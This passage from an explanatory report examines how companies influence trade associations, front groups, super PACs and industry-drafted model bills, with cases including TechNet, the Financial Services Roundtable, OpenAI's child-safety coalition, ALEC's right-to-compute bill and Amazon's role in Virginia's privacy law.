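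Associations became more likely to lobby after a new company arrived, mainly when that company was large for its industry. The effect was also concentrated in associations with low board turnover, and a large company's arrival made no clear difference in those with high turnover. The increases were at most a few percentage points, but only about 10% of associations lobbied in a typical year.

Steeply tiered dues made no such difference in the main analysis. When the researchers used a looser, automated method to match associations with lobbying records, large companies had more effect in associations with steep dues. The study therefore leaves open whether paying more gives a company more influence.

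The associations that gained a director from a company that lobbied had not already been moving toward lobbying faster than the others. This makes it more plausible that the new director caused the change. But an association that has decided to start lobbying might recruit a director from a company with lobbying experience. A new director might also just tell the others about a bill they had missed.

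The measure of turnover also has a weakness. An association counted as low-turnover if at least one identifiable company stayed on its board over four years. An association whose directors came mostly from private companies could count as high-turnover because the researchers couldn't tell where they worked. The difference between the two groups may therefore partly reflect how many public companies belonged to each association.

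The test also covers only whether an association lobbied, not what it asked for. A large company could persuade an association to start lobbying for something every member wanted.

### Spending and the largest firms' profits

Michael Barnett's *One Voice, But Whose Voice?* (2013) examined the spending of 148 major trade associations for signs that large firms control them. Associations spent more when the four largest firms in their industry became less profitable, but their spending was unrelated to the profitability of the whole industry. Buchanan and colleagues cite this as a sign that associations serve the dominant firms.

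If associations spent whatever their richest members could afford, spending should have fallen when those firms did badly. It rose, which suggests that associations respond to large firms' problems. But a new regulation or foreign competitor might hurt the largest firms first and the others soon afterwards, in which case the extra spending could help everyone. The result also doesn't show who ordered the spending or whether small members objected.

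### The Financial Services Roundtable expels 37 members

The Financial Services Roundtable began as an association of banks. It later changed its name and bylaws to admit other financial companies, and the insurer State Farm was among the nine that joined in one round, according to American Banker's *Roundtable's Membership Now Reflects New Image*.

In December 2017 the Roundtable's board reversed that decision. With about two months' notice, it restricted membership to the payment networks Visa and Mastercard and to banks with at least $25 billion in assets. Thirty-seven companies, nearly half the membership, had to leave, according to Egerod and colleagues. One of them was State Farm, whose chief executive was due to become the Roundtable's next chairman.

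The Roundtable then merged with the Clearing House Association, another banking group, to form the Bank Policy Institute. Sources told American Banker that the chief executives of the biggest banks pushed for the merger (*Trade group merger underscores big banks' lobbying shift*). The head of the Clearing House Association, who had earlier run regulatory policy at JPMorgan Chase, took charge of the new group.

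Many of the companies that had to leave were very large themselves, so this was not a clear case of control by the largest members. The main division was between banks and other financial companies. William Demchak, the chief executive of PNC, a bank that supported the change, complained that in the old Roundtable "you couldn't pick anything that was controversial" without angering half the members. The banks solved this problem by removing the members who disagreed. Egerod and colleagues point out that removing members this way can make an association more equal internally, because those who remain are more alike.

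The biggest banks also had to bargain with smaller ones over who could join the new group, as American Banker's *New bank lobbying group excludes Goldman and Morgan Stanley* describes. Regional banks didn't want too many Wall Street firms because the public still associated them with the 2008 financial crisis. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan also wanted to leave out Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse, partly because they were not mainly retail banks. None of the three was in the group at its launch.

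The regional banks wanted lobbyists in Congress and a political action committee to donate to lawmakers. Dimon and some other big-bank executives preferred a group that worked more like a think tank. Some regional banks discussed dropping out, and executives looked for a compromise that would limit the group's lobbying to a few issues. So smaller members can also threaten to leave, especially if several might go at once and the association needs their membership so that it looks less like a Wall Street club.

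### The Chamber of Commerce votes three times

In 1962 the US Chamber of Commerce supported President Kennedy's Trade Expansion Act, which gave the president more power to negotiate lower tariffs. Many members opposed it. Egerod and colleagues use the dispute to show how an association's procedures can help its leaders prevail.

The Chamber adopted a general policy favouring lower trade barriers in 1960. When Congress took up Kennedy's bill, the Chamber's board passed an emergency resolution supporting all of it except the aid for workers and companies harmed by imports. Such a resolution lasted only until the next annual meeting, where the members had to approve it. In April a Chamber witness told Congress that only a small minority disagreed.

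About 1,000 delegates met in Washington a few weeks later and argued for two hours over a statement about the aid. Opponents of free trade complained that they had no chance to vote directly on tariffs. The delegates rejected the statement.

A board member then pointed out that rejecting the proposal wouldn't stop the Chamber from supporting Kennedy's bill, because the 1960 policy would still apply. It would only stop the Chamber from opposing the aid, which most members disliked. The outgoing president called a second vote and lost again. The leadership won the third, over protests that half the delegates had already left.

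Congress kept the aid in the final law anyway. The Chamber's leaders had fought hard to keep supporting the bill, but they seem to have cared much less about the part that many members disliked most.

The vote is better evidence that leaders controlled the Chamber than that large companies did. The account doesn't record which companies' delegates were on each side, and the Chamber's members included local chambers as well as firms. Egerod and colleagues do, however, credit large companies with moving the Chamber toward free trade. The members might have stopped the leaders if the rules had made the 1960 policy expire sooner or had kept the president from repeating a lost vote.

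### When an association needs larger members

The National Association of Manufacturers, which took no position on Kennedy's bill, was also changing in these years. According to the historian Jennifer Delton, whose account Egerod and colleagues summarise, very conservative owners of smaller companies dominated it in the 1950s. Several of its presidents belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right anti-communist group.

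The association was losing 12 to 13% of its members a year, mostly because of mergers and cost-cutting. It could either shrink or recruit large manufacturers that would pay higher dues. Its managers sided with executives from the larger companies, and the association began rewriting its rules in 1961. By 1964, executives from companies such as General Electric and US Steel had replaced the old leaders on its executive committee, although most members were still smaller manufacturers.

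After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act that year, the association ran seminars that explained the law to thousands of businesspeople and encouraged them to hire Black workers. It would probably have done less if it had followed the views of its average member more closely.

When members left in the 1950s, large companies gained influence because the association needed to replace the lost money, even though most of those who left weren't protesting its politics. A large company may therefore not have to threaten anyone if the staff already know how much the association relies on its dues.

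### Small members and staff

Small members have some power because an association needs them in order to look representative. After the new banking group left out Goldman Sachs and the other two firms, people familiar with those firms' thinking questioned how it could claim to speak for the industry. The same objection would apply to an association that lost most of its small companies. Egerod and colleagues suggest this may be why weighted voting is uncommon, since a small firm has less reason to join if its vote hardly counts.

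Small firms may stay in an association that mostly serves large ones because, according to Buchanan and colleagues, they may have no other way to organise. A small software company might also prefer a state bill that Google's lawyers helped to weaken over one that nobody had lobbied on, even if Google gained more from the changes.

An association's staff can also take control from members of every size. Buchanan and colleagues describe a Dutch tour operators' association that pushed for changes environmental campaigners wanted, even though most of its members opposed them. It could do this because the companies depended on its well-known consumer label.

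The journalist Alyssa Katz has argued that Tom Donohue, the US Chamber's long-serving president, captured the organisation and used it to promote his own politics. Egerod and colleagues doubt that such strong control by an executive is common when companies can leave so easily. But their data do show that executives last longer than boards. 47% of associations ever kept at least half of their directors over four years, whereas 72% had a chief executive who stayed that long. Over ten years, the figures were 3% and 27%.

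Director turnover makes it harder for the same few people to run an association for long, but a company can keep its seat by sending someone else. The figures on boards count people rather than companies, so they can miss this.

### Who sits on technology and chip associations' boards

TechNet's board lists show that Nasdaq kept its seat on the Executive Council when its representative changed. Ed Knight joined in 2018 and served nearly four terms, and John Zecca joined when Knight left in 2026. Of the nine companies on the council in spring 2025, all but Zoom were still there in 2026.

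According to TechNet, the council's ten members in 2026 were executives from Google, Amazon, Intuit, Nasdaq, Etsy, Box, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and three less well-known companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both joined TechNet, but neither had an executive on the council, and neither did Meta or Microsoft.

Google's president of global affairs holds one seat in ten at TechNet. Several of the other companies are more likely to buy advanced AI models than to train them, so they could have good reasons of their own to oppose a state AI law, or to support one that protects customers. This weakens the suspicion that Google steers TechNet's lobbying on those laws while Etsy and Box make the group look broader.

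The absence of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft from the council is only weak evidence that they don't influence TechNet. Any of them could do so by helping its staff draft a position or, if it is a member, through its dues. A company might prefer to exert influence without a seat because it could more easily deny responsibility. A member may also have joined mainly for early warning of new bills.

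Google, Meta and other funders of the Chamber of Progress have no seats on its board, so board lists also can't show how much influence they have had on it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Board of Directors* (2025) lists executives from 20 companies, including makers of AI chips such as Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Broadcom and Micron. Much smaller chipmakers, such as Lattice and Silicon Labs, also have a seat each. Nvidia's representative is its general counsel, while most of the other companies send their chief executives.

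The chair of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) moves between companies. A Texas Instruments executive held the post in 2024, according to the association's list for that year, and the head of Sandisk held it in 2025. The board then chose Lisa Su of AMD, and the association represents 99% of the US industry by revenue, according to SIA's *Dr. Lisa Su, AMD Chair and CEO, Elected Chair* (2025). A year later the post went to the head of Cirrus Logic, a much smaller company, according to SIA's *John Forsyth, Cirrus Logic President and CEO, Elected Chair* (2026).

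Nvidia therefore doesn't appear to dominate the association's formal posts, even though it is the leading maker of AI chips. It could still shape the association's position on export controls, where it has much more at stake than a company that makes few advanced chips. If the other members don't care much, Nvidia could get the position it wants with one seat and a well-prepared lawyer. AMD and Intel also sell AI chips and may want the same position.

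SEMI represents chipmakers and the companies that supply and equip chip factories, and its members elect its directors. SEMI says it has more than 3,000 member companies and 18 voting directors, who can each serve up to five three-year terms. A director who keeps winning re-election could therefore serve for 15 years.

An IBM executive who works on open-source AI sits on the board of the AI Alliance's membership association. IBM may value the seat because it wants open models to remain legal and widely used, but other members presumably joined for the same reason.

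The associations' tax returns don't show what each company paid or how it voted, so they would add little to these lists. The test by Egerod and colleagues would also be of limited use, because TechNet already lobbies and a new director couldn't make it start. If OpenAI or Anthropic gained a seat on TechNet's council, it would be more useful to compare TechNet's positions on AI bills before and after, especially on clauses where the new member's interests differed from Google's.

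## Front groups and coalitions that hide their funders

A front group presents itself as independent while a company or industry funds and directs it. A trade association, by contrast, tells legislators which industry it represents, even if its largest members run it. Front groups often produce astroturf, organised advocacy made to look like spontaneous public support. Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas coined the term.

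*Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) quotes the head of a public relations firm on how his staff produced letters from the public. Callers asked people whether they would write a letter, then passed those who agreed to a writer, who drafted it for them. The firm varied the stamps and envelopes, and sometimes copied an elderly woman's letter by hand onto stationery decorated with cats.

### Funding, direction and disclosure

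Identifying a front group requires asking who funds it, who controls it, and what it tells its supporters and lawmakers.

| Body | Who funds it | Who directs it | What supporters and lawmakers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Member companies, mainly through dues | A board, mostly of members' executives | Which industry it represents |
| Open coalition | Its participants | Its participants | Who has joined or signed |
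| Super PAC | Donors, without limits on amounts | Its organisers, independently of candidates | Donors' names, from federal filings |
| Front group | A company or industry | The same company or industry | That it is independent |

People for the West! called itself a grassroots campaign for western communities, but corporate sponsors supplied 96% of its money in 1992. Its chair at the time was the mining company Asarco's director of state legislative affairs. The group defended an 1872 law that let mining companies buy public land for $5 an acre.

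A trade association can also pay for advocacy in another group's name. Lyon and Maxwell describe a public relations firm, paid by the drug industry's association, that collected signatures on the letterhead of the Consumer Alliance, a Michigan non-profit that opposed laws to lower drug prices.

A group can take corporate money without being a front group. The Chamber of Progress, for example, takes money from Google and others but names its corporate partners. Whether funders direct a group is usually the hardest thing to establish.

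### Why hidden sponsorship can persuade a lawmaker

Lyon and Maxwell's model explains why a company would pay someone else to make an argument it could make itself. Suppose a lawmaker is deciding how strictly to regulate a new factory. The factory's harm is equally likely to be 4 or 8, and the lawmaker wants the strictness of the rules to match it. Without more information, the lawmaker chooses 6.

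The company knows how harmful its factory is but wants the weakest rules regardless. It would lobby just as hard for a dangerous factory as for a safe one, so the lawmaker can't tell from its lobbying which kind it has.

A local group that wants the jobs is more believable because it also cares about the harm. Suppose it prefers rules 3 points weaker than the lawmaker does, so it wants rules at 1 if the harm is 4 and at 5 if the harm is 8. Its loss is the squared distance between the actual rules and the ones it prefers, plus 20 if it lobbies.

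If the harm is low, persuading the lawmaker to choose 4 instead of 8 cuts the group's loss from 49 to 9. That gain of 40 is worth the cost of lobbying. If the harm is high, the same change cuts the loss only from 9 to 1. That gain of 8 is not worth the cost, so the group does not lobby. The lawmaker can therefore take the group's lobbying as a sign that the factory is fairly safe.

In general, if *a* is the gap between high and low harm and *b* is how much weaker the group wants the rules to be, its lobbying is informative when the cost *l* satisfies

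*a*(2*b* − *a*) ≤ *l* ≤ *a*(2*b* + *a*)

In the example, *l* has to be between 8 and 40. Below 8, the group would lobby even for a dangerous factory. Above 40, it wouldn't lobby even for a safe one.

Now suppose the company knows that the harm is high and secretly offers the group 12. The payment covers the difference between the cost of lobbying and the group's gain of 8, so the group lobbies. A lawmaker who doesn't suspect the payment sets the rules at 4 instead of 8.

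Lawmakers know this happens, but they can't investigate every campaign. If they rarely investigate, they stop learning anything from the group's lobbying and go back to setting the rules' strictness at 6, which is still better for the company than 8. If the company's loss is the square of the strictness, the drop from 8 to 6 saves it 28 for a payment of 12. Some of the harm falls on honest supporters, who now get rules of 6 for a safe factory when they would otherwise have got 4.

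To deter the secret payment in this example, the lawmaker would have to investigate about 64% of lobbying campaigns. Requiring disclosure would take much less effort. The company pays only when the harm is high, so a public payment would reveal that the harm is high. The company would therefore stop paying, and the lawmaker could trust the group again.

Disclosure could even help the company. Before it knows how harmful its factory will be, it expects to lose 42 on average if secret payments are possible and nobody investigates, but only 40 if they are impossible. Once it learns that the harm is high, however, it wants to pay anyway.

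Early drafts of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 would have made companies report spending on astroturf, but those provisions didn't survive in committee. Lyon and Maxwell doubt that disclosure would have solved the problem. A company could use what they call a bear hug, openly paying a group to lobby every time, or never, before anyone knew how serious the harm was. Lawmakers would see the payment but learn nothing from whether the group lobbied. A company could also reduce the worst possible harm just enough that its opponents no longer thought it worth lobbying.

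The model leaves out other ways a lawmaker might learn about the factory, such as asking an independent engineer. In the model, the group also knows who is paying, but in real campaigns the people lending their names may not.

### How audiences react when they learn who paid

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with members of the public in which front groups' messages shifted attitudes on the issue and improved the groups' own image. When participants learned who was behind the messages, these gains faded and their opinions of the corporate sponsors got worse.

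In *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2013) tested responses to attack advertisements by outside groups. People who saw information about a group's donors supported the attacked candidate more, which suggests that they discounted the advertisement.

Neither experiment tested legislators, who hear from lobbyists every day and may already suspect a sponsor. The results also depend on people receiving the information, so a donor's name in a state database will do little to sway people who never look it up.

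### Net neutrality comments and the American Edge Project

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million public comments. The New York Attorney General's office found in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

Broadband for America, a group funded by the largest broadband companies, had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million comments for repeal. Its contractors were supposed to recruit real people, often with prizes or gift cards, but mostly fabricated their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, though they thought the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. A college student who supported the rules also submitted 7.7 million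 comments under made-up names.

The commission's leadership already favoured repeal, and the comments gave it apparent public support for that position. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, by contrast, the industry tries to persuade a neutral regulator.

Facebook, now Meta, helped set up the American Edge Project, which presented itself as a coalition and argued that tighter regulation of American technology companies would help China. The Washington Post reported Facebook's involvement before the launch, but the extent of its funding became public only later. According to a 2022 Post investigation, the group's tax filing for the period to October 2020 showed $4 million in contributions, all from Facebook.

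### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to protect children who use AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, had co-sponsored it. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other major technology groups had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

Common Sense then took the issue to voters with a ballot initiative, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, whereas Common Sense wanted to bar children from some AI systems. Under the terms of both initiatives, the one with more votes would prevail, so OpenAI could have defeated the stricter measure without persuading anyone to vote against it.

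On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it had written the combined measure. The act would ban advertising aimed at children, require independent safety audits, and make companies use age assurance, meaning technology that estimates or checks a user's age.

Up to this point OpenAI had acted in its own name. But the day before the announcement, three of its lawyers had formed a political action committee that became the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, according to *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), a VPN company's blog post that retells an investigation by the San Francisco Standard.

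OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a campaign form that the company signed on 22 January, gives the committee's full name as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety". The form also names Microsoft because it traces OpenAI's ownership, but this doesn't show that Microsoft had any part in the coalition. The form doesn't include the amount OpenAI contributed.

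OpenAI pledged $10 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, or "no less than" that amount, according to two people with knowledge of the arrangement cited in MEXC's *OpenAI backs child safety group’s AI ballot fight*. Both figures concern the campaign for the measure, and neither shows what OpenAI spent on the coalition.

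The coalition told child safety groups much less about OpenAI's involvement than OpenAI had told the state. In February the coalition's emails described the initiative as sponsored by Common Sense, and OpenAI's name appeared only in the small print of an attached flyer. By March that small print was gone, and neither the coalition's home page nor its membership page mentioned the company.

By then the backers had also turned from the ballot to the Legislature. On 4 February Common Cause (2026) and other organisations had written to the chairs of four legislative committees about their concerns with the measure, and Common Sense had put the ballot campaign on hold after meeting its critics. The coalition now asked groups to endorse a list of child safety principles, which the Standard considered vague but fairly uncontroversial.

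The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with fourteen member organisations. Two of them resigned after learning about OpenAI's involvement, and a third first heard of it when the Standard called. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails pretty misleading. The emails had also named some Assembly members' offices as collaborators, but the members told the Standard that they hadn't discussed any bill with the coalition.

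The Standard asked Thomas Lyon, who co-authored the astroturf model, to look at the coalition's website, and he judged that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". The coalition also fits the definition of a front group fairly well, because OpenAI was its only funder, OpenAI's lawyers founded it, and its outreach left out both facts. The evidence is weakest on whether OpenAI directed the coalition day to day, since public affairs firms handled the outreach and little is known about who approved their emails.

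In OpenAI's defence, its support for the Act was public from January. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* cites an NBC Bay Area report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition. A group that followed the news could have worked out that the company was involved, but probably not that it was paying for everything.

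OpenAI had an obvious reason to keep its name out of the emails. In March, the privacy organisation EPIC (2026) and other groups urged the company to withdraw the ballot measure, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. Some advocates would have distrusted any proposal from the company, however good, and for that reason would have wanted to know who was behind this one.

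Critics also pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs World, a company that sells age verification. Age checks could bring World customers. This is a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove a motive, because OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to care about chatbot rules.

OpenAI didn't reply to Gizmodo's questions about the coalition. In August, however, it claimed credit for the policy. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of Senate Bill 1119, a chatbot bill, and cited its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". Like the ballot measure, the bill included age checks, independent audits and limits on targeted advertising.

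Newsom signed the law on 10 September. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies that fail to act could face legal liability. So OpenAI ended up publicly supporting a law that could expose it to lawsuits, which is hard to reconcile with the view that it only wanted protection from them.

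A less generous interpretation is that some law was coming anyway and OpenAI worked to get one it could accept. Its letter praised legislators for preserving teenagers' access and "responsible uses of memory", both important for ChatGPT. Nothing in the public record shows whether the coalition's endorsements affected the bill. Drafts and correspondence from the spring might show this, especially if legislators cited the member groups as independent supporters.

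### Leading the Future and Public First Action

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. According to Fortune (2025), it opposes policies that it believes "stifle innovation" in AI and planned to support friendly candidates of both parties in the 2026 midterms. By November 2026 it had received over $140 million. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

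The network is hard to call a front group, because its purpose is public and super PACs must report their donors. Voters may still be unsure who is addressing them, because the network works through Think Big in Democratic primaries and American Mission in Republican ones, and neither name suggests a connection with AI.

Leading the Future isn't clearly OpenAI's group either. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave as an individual, and a statement in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* attributes all the group's decisions to two political strategists, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto. But OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was consulted when the super PAC was starting up. He has since said that he has no current involvement and dislikes some of its activities. OpenAI can benefit from its president's spending while disowning the tactics,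 even if nobody planned this.

Build American AI, the advocacy arm of the Leading the Future network, is harder to classify because, as a non-profit, it doesn't have to name its donors publicly. An OpenAI spokesperson told Transformer that neither the company nor Brockman and his wife, Anna, had donated to the group or been involved with it. If that is right, the group isn't a front for OpenAI. But the denial wouldn't cover any money that Brockman gave to Leading the Future and the network then passed on, and it doesn't identify who else funds the group.

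Public First Action is a non-profit that can keep its donors private. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025 to campaign for AI safeguards, transparency and controls on chip exports. Anthropic publicly announced a $20 million donation in February 2026, so that support can be traced to the company.

Anthropic's announcement distinguishes this case from the California coalition, but it doesn't show who directs the group. Public First Action supports export controls that Anthropic also wants, and transparency rules may burden Anthropic less than competitors that publish less about their models. Carson and Stewart may well have held these views before the group received the money. A funder can also choose a group that already shares its views, and then it doesn't need to direct the group.

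The super PACs allied with Public First Action are called "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values". Their names don't mention AI, and neither do those of Think Big and American Mission. To find out whether an AI company helped pay for an advertisement, a voter has to look up the super PAC's filings. If those list a non-profit as the donor, the voter also has to find out who funded the non-profit, which may be impossible unless a donor has disclosed its contribution, as Anthropic did.

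## Model bills drafted by industry and passed from state to state

A model bill is a text that somebody outside a legislature drafts for lawmakers in several states to introduce. Companies, trade associations and campaign groups on the left and right all write them. The only names on a bill are those of the legislators who sponsor it, so a company can write a state law without being named in the text. By contrast, a front group's funders may appear in a state filing.

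The best-known source of business-backed model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose corporate sponsors the 2011 leak exposed. Conservative activists founded it in 1973 to bring companies and state legislators together. It has more than 2,000 legislators as members, according to Morabito (2026), in *State AI Policy Toolkit*, an ALEC publication. Companies supply most of the money. They paid $7,000 to $25,000 a year in dues while legislators paid $50, as Hertel-Fernandez (2014) reported in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*

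### From a company's draft to a state law

Companies, lawyers and other outside sources draft most ALEC bills, according to ALEC's policy director. A task force of legislators and company representatives then debates each draft and votes on it. If ALEC's board approves the text, ALEC publishes it, and any legislator can introduce it in their own state. The bill then goes through committees, amendments and votes like any other. ALEC can also supply research and expert witnesses.

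Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled that as a legislator he took ideas home from ALEC meetings and would "disguise them a little bit" before calling them his own.

The New York Times obtained minutes of ALEC's meetings and reported that corporate members sometimes killed draft model bills that most legislators on a task force preferred. ALEC maintains that legislators have the final say over the bills.

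Task forces also help ALEC avoid limiting itself, as broad business associations do, to positions that all its members can accept. Private prison companies, for example, worked on sentencing bills in the criminal justice task force without needing to satisfy drug makers or insurers. Hertel-Fernandez adds that ALEC can worry less about offending some of its members because it has few competitors offering the same service.

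Trade associations use ALEC too. The National Restaurant Association worked with it to distribute a bill that would stop cities from requiring paid sick leave. A restaurant chain's position can then pass through two organisations before it reaches a legislator.

### Why legislators with few staff use model bills

Many state legislators work part-time. In 2012 Gene Whisnant, one such legislator in Oregon, said his staff consisted of his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who came in three days a week when the legislature wasn't in session. A model bill saves these legislators the work of drafting a law and researching its effects.

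Hertel-Fernandez tested whether this explains ALEC's success, using an internal ALEC scorecard that listed 231 state enactments of its bills in 1995. Virginia had the most, with 21, and the median state had three. He combined the scorecard with a survey in which legislators reported how they spent their time. His statistical model predicted about 14 ALEC laws in a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy and about two where they spent the most.

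A second test covered 1,236 legislators in ten states. Just over half had written or sponsored at least one ALEC bill. ALEC bills made up 15% of the average legislator's bills but only 3% of the median legislator's, so a minority relied heavily on ALEC. Hertel-Fernandez used committee leadership posts as a measure of access to staff and expertise.

| Legislators | Predicted share of bills from ALEC, no leadership posts | With three or more posts |
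|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 7% |
| Most conservative | 35% | 10% |

Leadership posts made no clear difference among the most liberal legislators, so a shortage of staff seems to matter mainly for legislators who already agree with ALEC. ALEC helps these allies get more done, but there is less evidence that it converts opponents.

These are correlations from a single year. New legislators may copy bills because they want a quick achievement, even if they have enough staff to write their own. ALEC might also have exaggerated its record, but the scorecard was for internal use, and Hertel-Fernandez matched nearly all the listed proposals in the ten states to actual legislation.

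### Counting copied bills

Researchers can also look for model bills by comparing their wording with state legislation. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared nearly 1,000 leaked model bills with state bills from 1995 to 2013. They used a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled by people, to find bills that shared a model bill's specific language or its underlying concepts.

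In 2019 USA TODAY, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a larger search, covering nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. The two newspapers found that over eight years legislators had copied at least 10,000 bills almost entirely from model bills. More than 2,100 of the copied bills became law. The political scientist Farrell (2019) pointed out in *The Lavatories of Democracy* that others had measured this before, although one of the reporters had suggested that nobody had.

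About 1% of the bills the newspapers examined were copied, and more than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. Others came from liberal groups or had little to do with business, such as bills that made it easier for members of the military to vote.

Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored one, but 20 didn't know where their bill came from or said they had written at least part of it. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania Republican, was stunned to learn that he had sponsored 72. He was the main sponsor of only one, a workplace smoking ban from a liberal group, and had co-sponsored the others after reading short memos that didn't include the bills' text.

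Matching text can show that two bills share an origin, but not that the model bill changed what a legislature did. About a fifth of the copied bills became law, but lobbyists presumably choose states where they expect to win, and some of those legislatures would have passed something similar anyway. Text matching also misses bills that restate a model bill's idea in new words, so it can understate influence as well as overstate it.

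Matching text between bills does not necessarily identify the original author. If a company drafts a bill for one state and a second state copies it, the match traces the second bill to the first state's legislature, not to the company.

### Amazon and Virginia's privacy law

Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act is an example. A delegate introduced it on 20 January 2021, and both chambers had passed versions by 5 February, according to Inside Privacy. The governor signed it on 2 March. The law let consumers get a copy of the data companies held on them, but it didn't let them sue companies that broke the rules.

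Amazon wrote the bill, according to Reuters' *How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections*, which drew on confidential company documents. Amazon had increased its political donations in Virginia tenfold over the previous five years. A contract lobbyist for the company gave the finished text to Senator David Marsden's office, according to Captain Compliance, a privacy services vendor.

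But Marsden, a lead sponsor, told Government Technology that the bill drew a little on California's law and a lot on a bill in Washington state. Both accounts can be true if Amazon's draft adapted the Washington bill. In that case, a text-matching program would have traced Virginia's law to Washington's legislature and missed Amazon's role.

Amazon and Microsoft both testified for the bill, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that called the measure very weak. Legislators could therefore tell that Amazon supported the bill, but it became widely known only later that Amazon had written it. Authorship matters because legislators may be more suspicious of a company's own draft than of a colleague's bill that the company likes.

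Virginia Public Access Project's *HB2307* lists 17 organisations that voluntarily disclosed lobbying on the House version, including Google, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and Volkswagen, but not which side each took. The Senate version passed the House by 89 votes to 9, so Amazon may have done more to secure a favourable text than to secure the votes. Legislators who wanted some privacy law could support this one without writing a stricter alternative.

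Virginia's bill became the industry's preferred template for other states, according to Issue One (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on money in politics. In Connecticut, technology and healthcare coalitions steadily weakened a stronger bill. In Alaska and Utah, lobbyists overwhelmed part-time legislatures with few staff. Captain Compliance reports that more than a dozen states followed Virginia's law.

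In June 2026 Vermont became the 23rd state with a comprehensive privacy law, according to LexisNexis. That total includes California's law, which came before Virginia's, so it is not the number of states that copied Virginia.

Once Virginia had passed the bill, lobbyists elsewhere could present the text as another state's law instead of Amazon's draft. Legislators also had an ordinary reason to use it, since similar laws make compliance easier for companies that operate in several states. Each new copy would have made Amazon's role in the original harder to see.

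### ALEC's AI bills and the right to compute

ALEC's 2026 toolkit recommends seven model texts on AI. Two extend existing criminal laws to sexual deepfakes, and another confirms that discrimination is still illegal when a company uses AI to do it. The other four oppose special taxes on AI, create a state office to study AI rules and grant temporary exemptions from them, endorse free-market policies, and establish a "right to compute".

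Under ALEC's model Right to Compute Act, a government may restrict the lawful use of computing only if the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The test is similar to the strictest one American courts use for laws that limit fundamental rights. Compelling interests under the bill include acting against fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centres, and managing risks at critical infrastructure.

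Montana enacted the first such law in April 2025, and Morabito writes that it helped inspire ALEC's model. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes the law and the model as nearly identical. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, which supports these bills, write that the Frontier Institute, a Montana think tank, worked on the law.

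New Hampshire's House unanimously passed a right-to-compute bill in 2026. The bill built on ALEC's text, according to *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026), a letter to a state Senate committee from ALEC's lobbying affiliate, ALEC Action. The bill then went to interim study and did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*). An Idaho bill failed in committee, and legislators in Ohio and South Carolina introduced their own bills. Montana appears to be the only state with a right-to-compute law as of late 2026.

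Opposition to data centres probably made these bills harder to pass. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) found that about 11% of bills on data centres in the 2026 sessions offered or increased incentives for building them, down from about 32% in an earlier count.

Supporters argue that the right protects people who own laptops and home servers as well as large companies. But it could weaken safety rules for frontier AI developers. Barkley and Chinault cite California's SB 1047, a vetoed AI safety bill, as an example of an infringement because its requirements depended on a model's scale and computing power. They acknowledge the bill was meant to cover only the largest developers.

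A right-to-compute law may have limited effect on new state laws, since a legislature can usually override an earlier statute by passing another. It would restrict cities and state agencies more, because they can't override a state statute.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft could benefit from such laws, but that doesn't show any of them wrote or paid for the model bill. Gizmodo reports that Meta has advertised data centres as a source of jobs in several state capitals, which shows an interest in the subject but doesn't link the company to ALEC's text. ALEC doesn't publish a list of its paying members, according to the Harvard Political Review, so outsiders can't easily rule out a developer's involvement either.

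### OpenAI and Anthropic lobby the states openly

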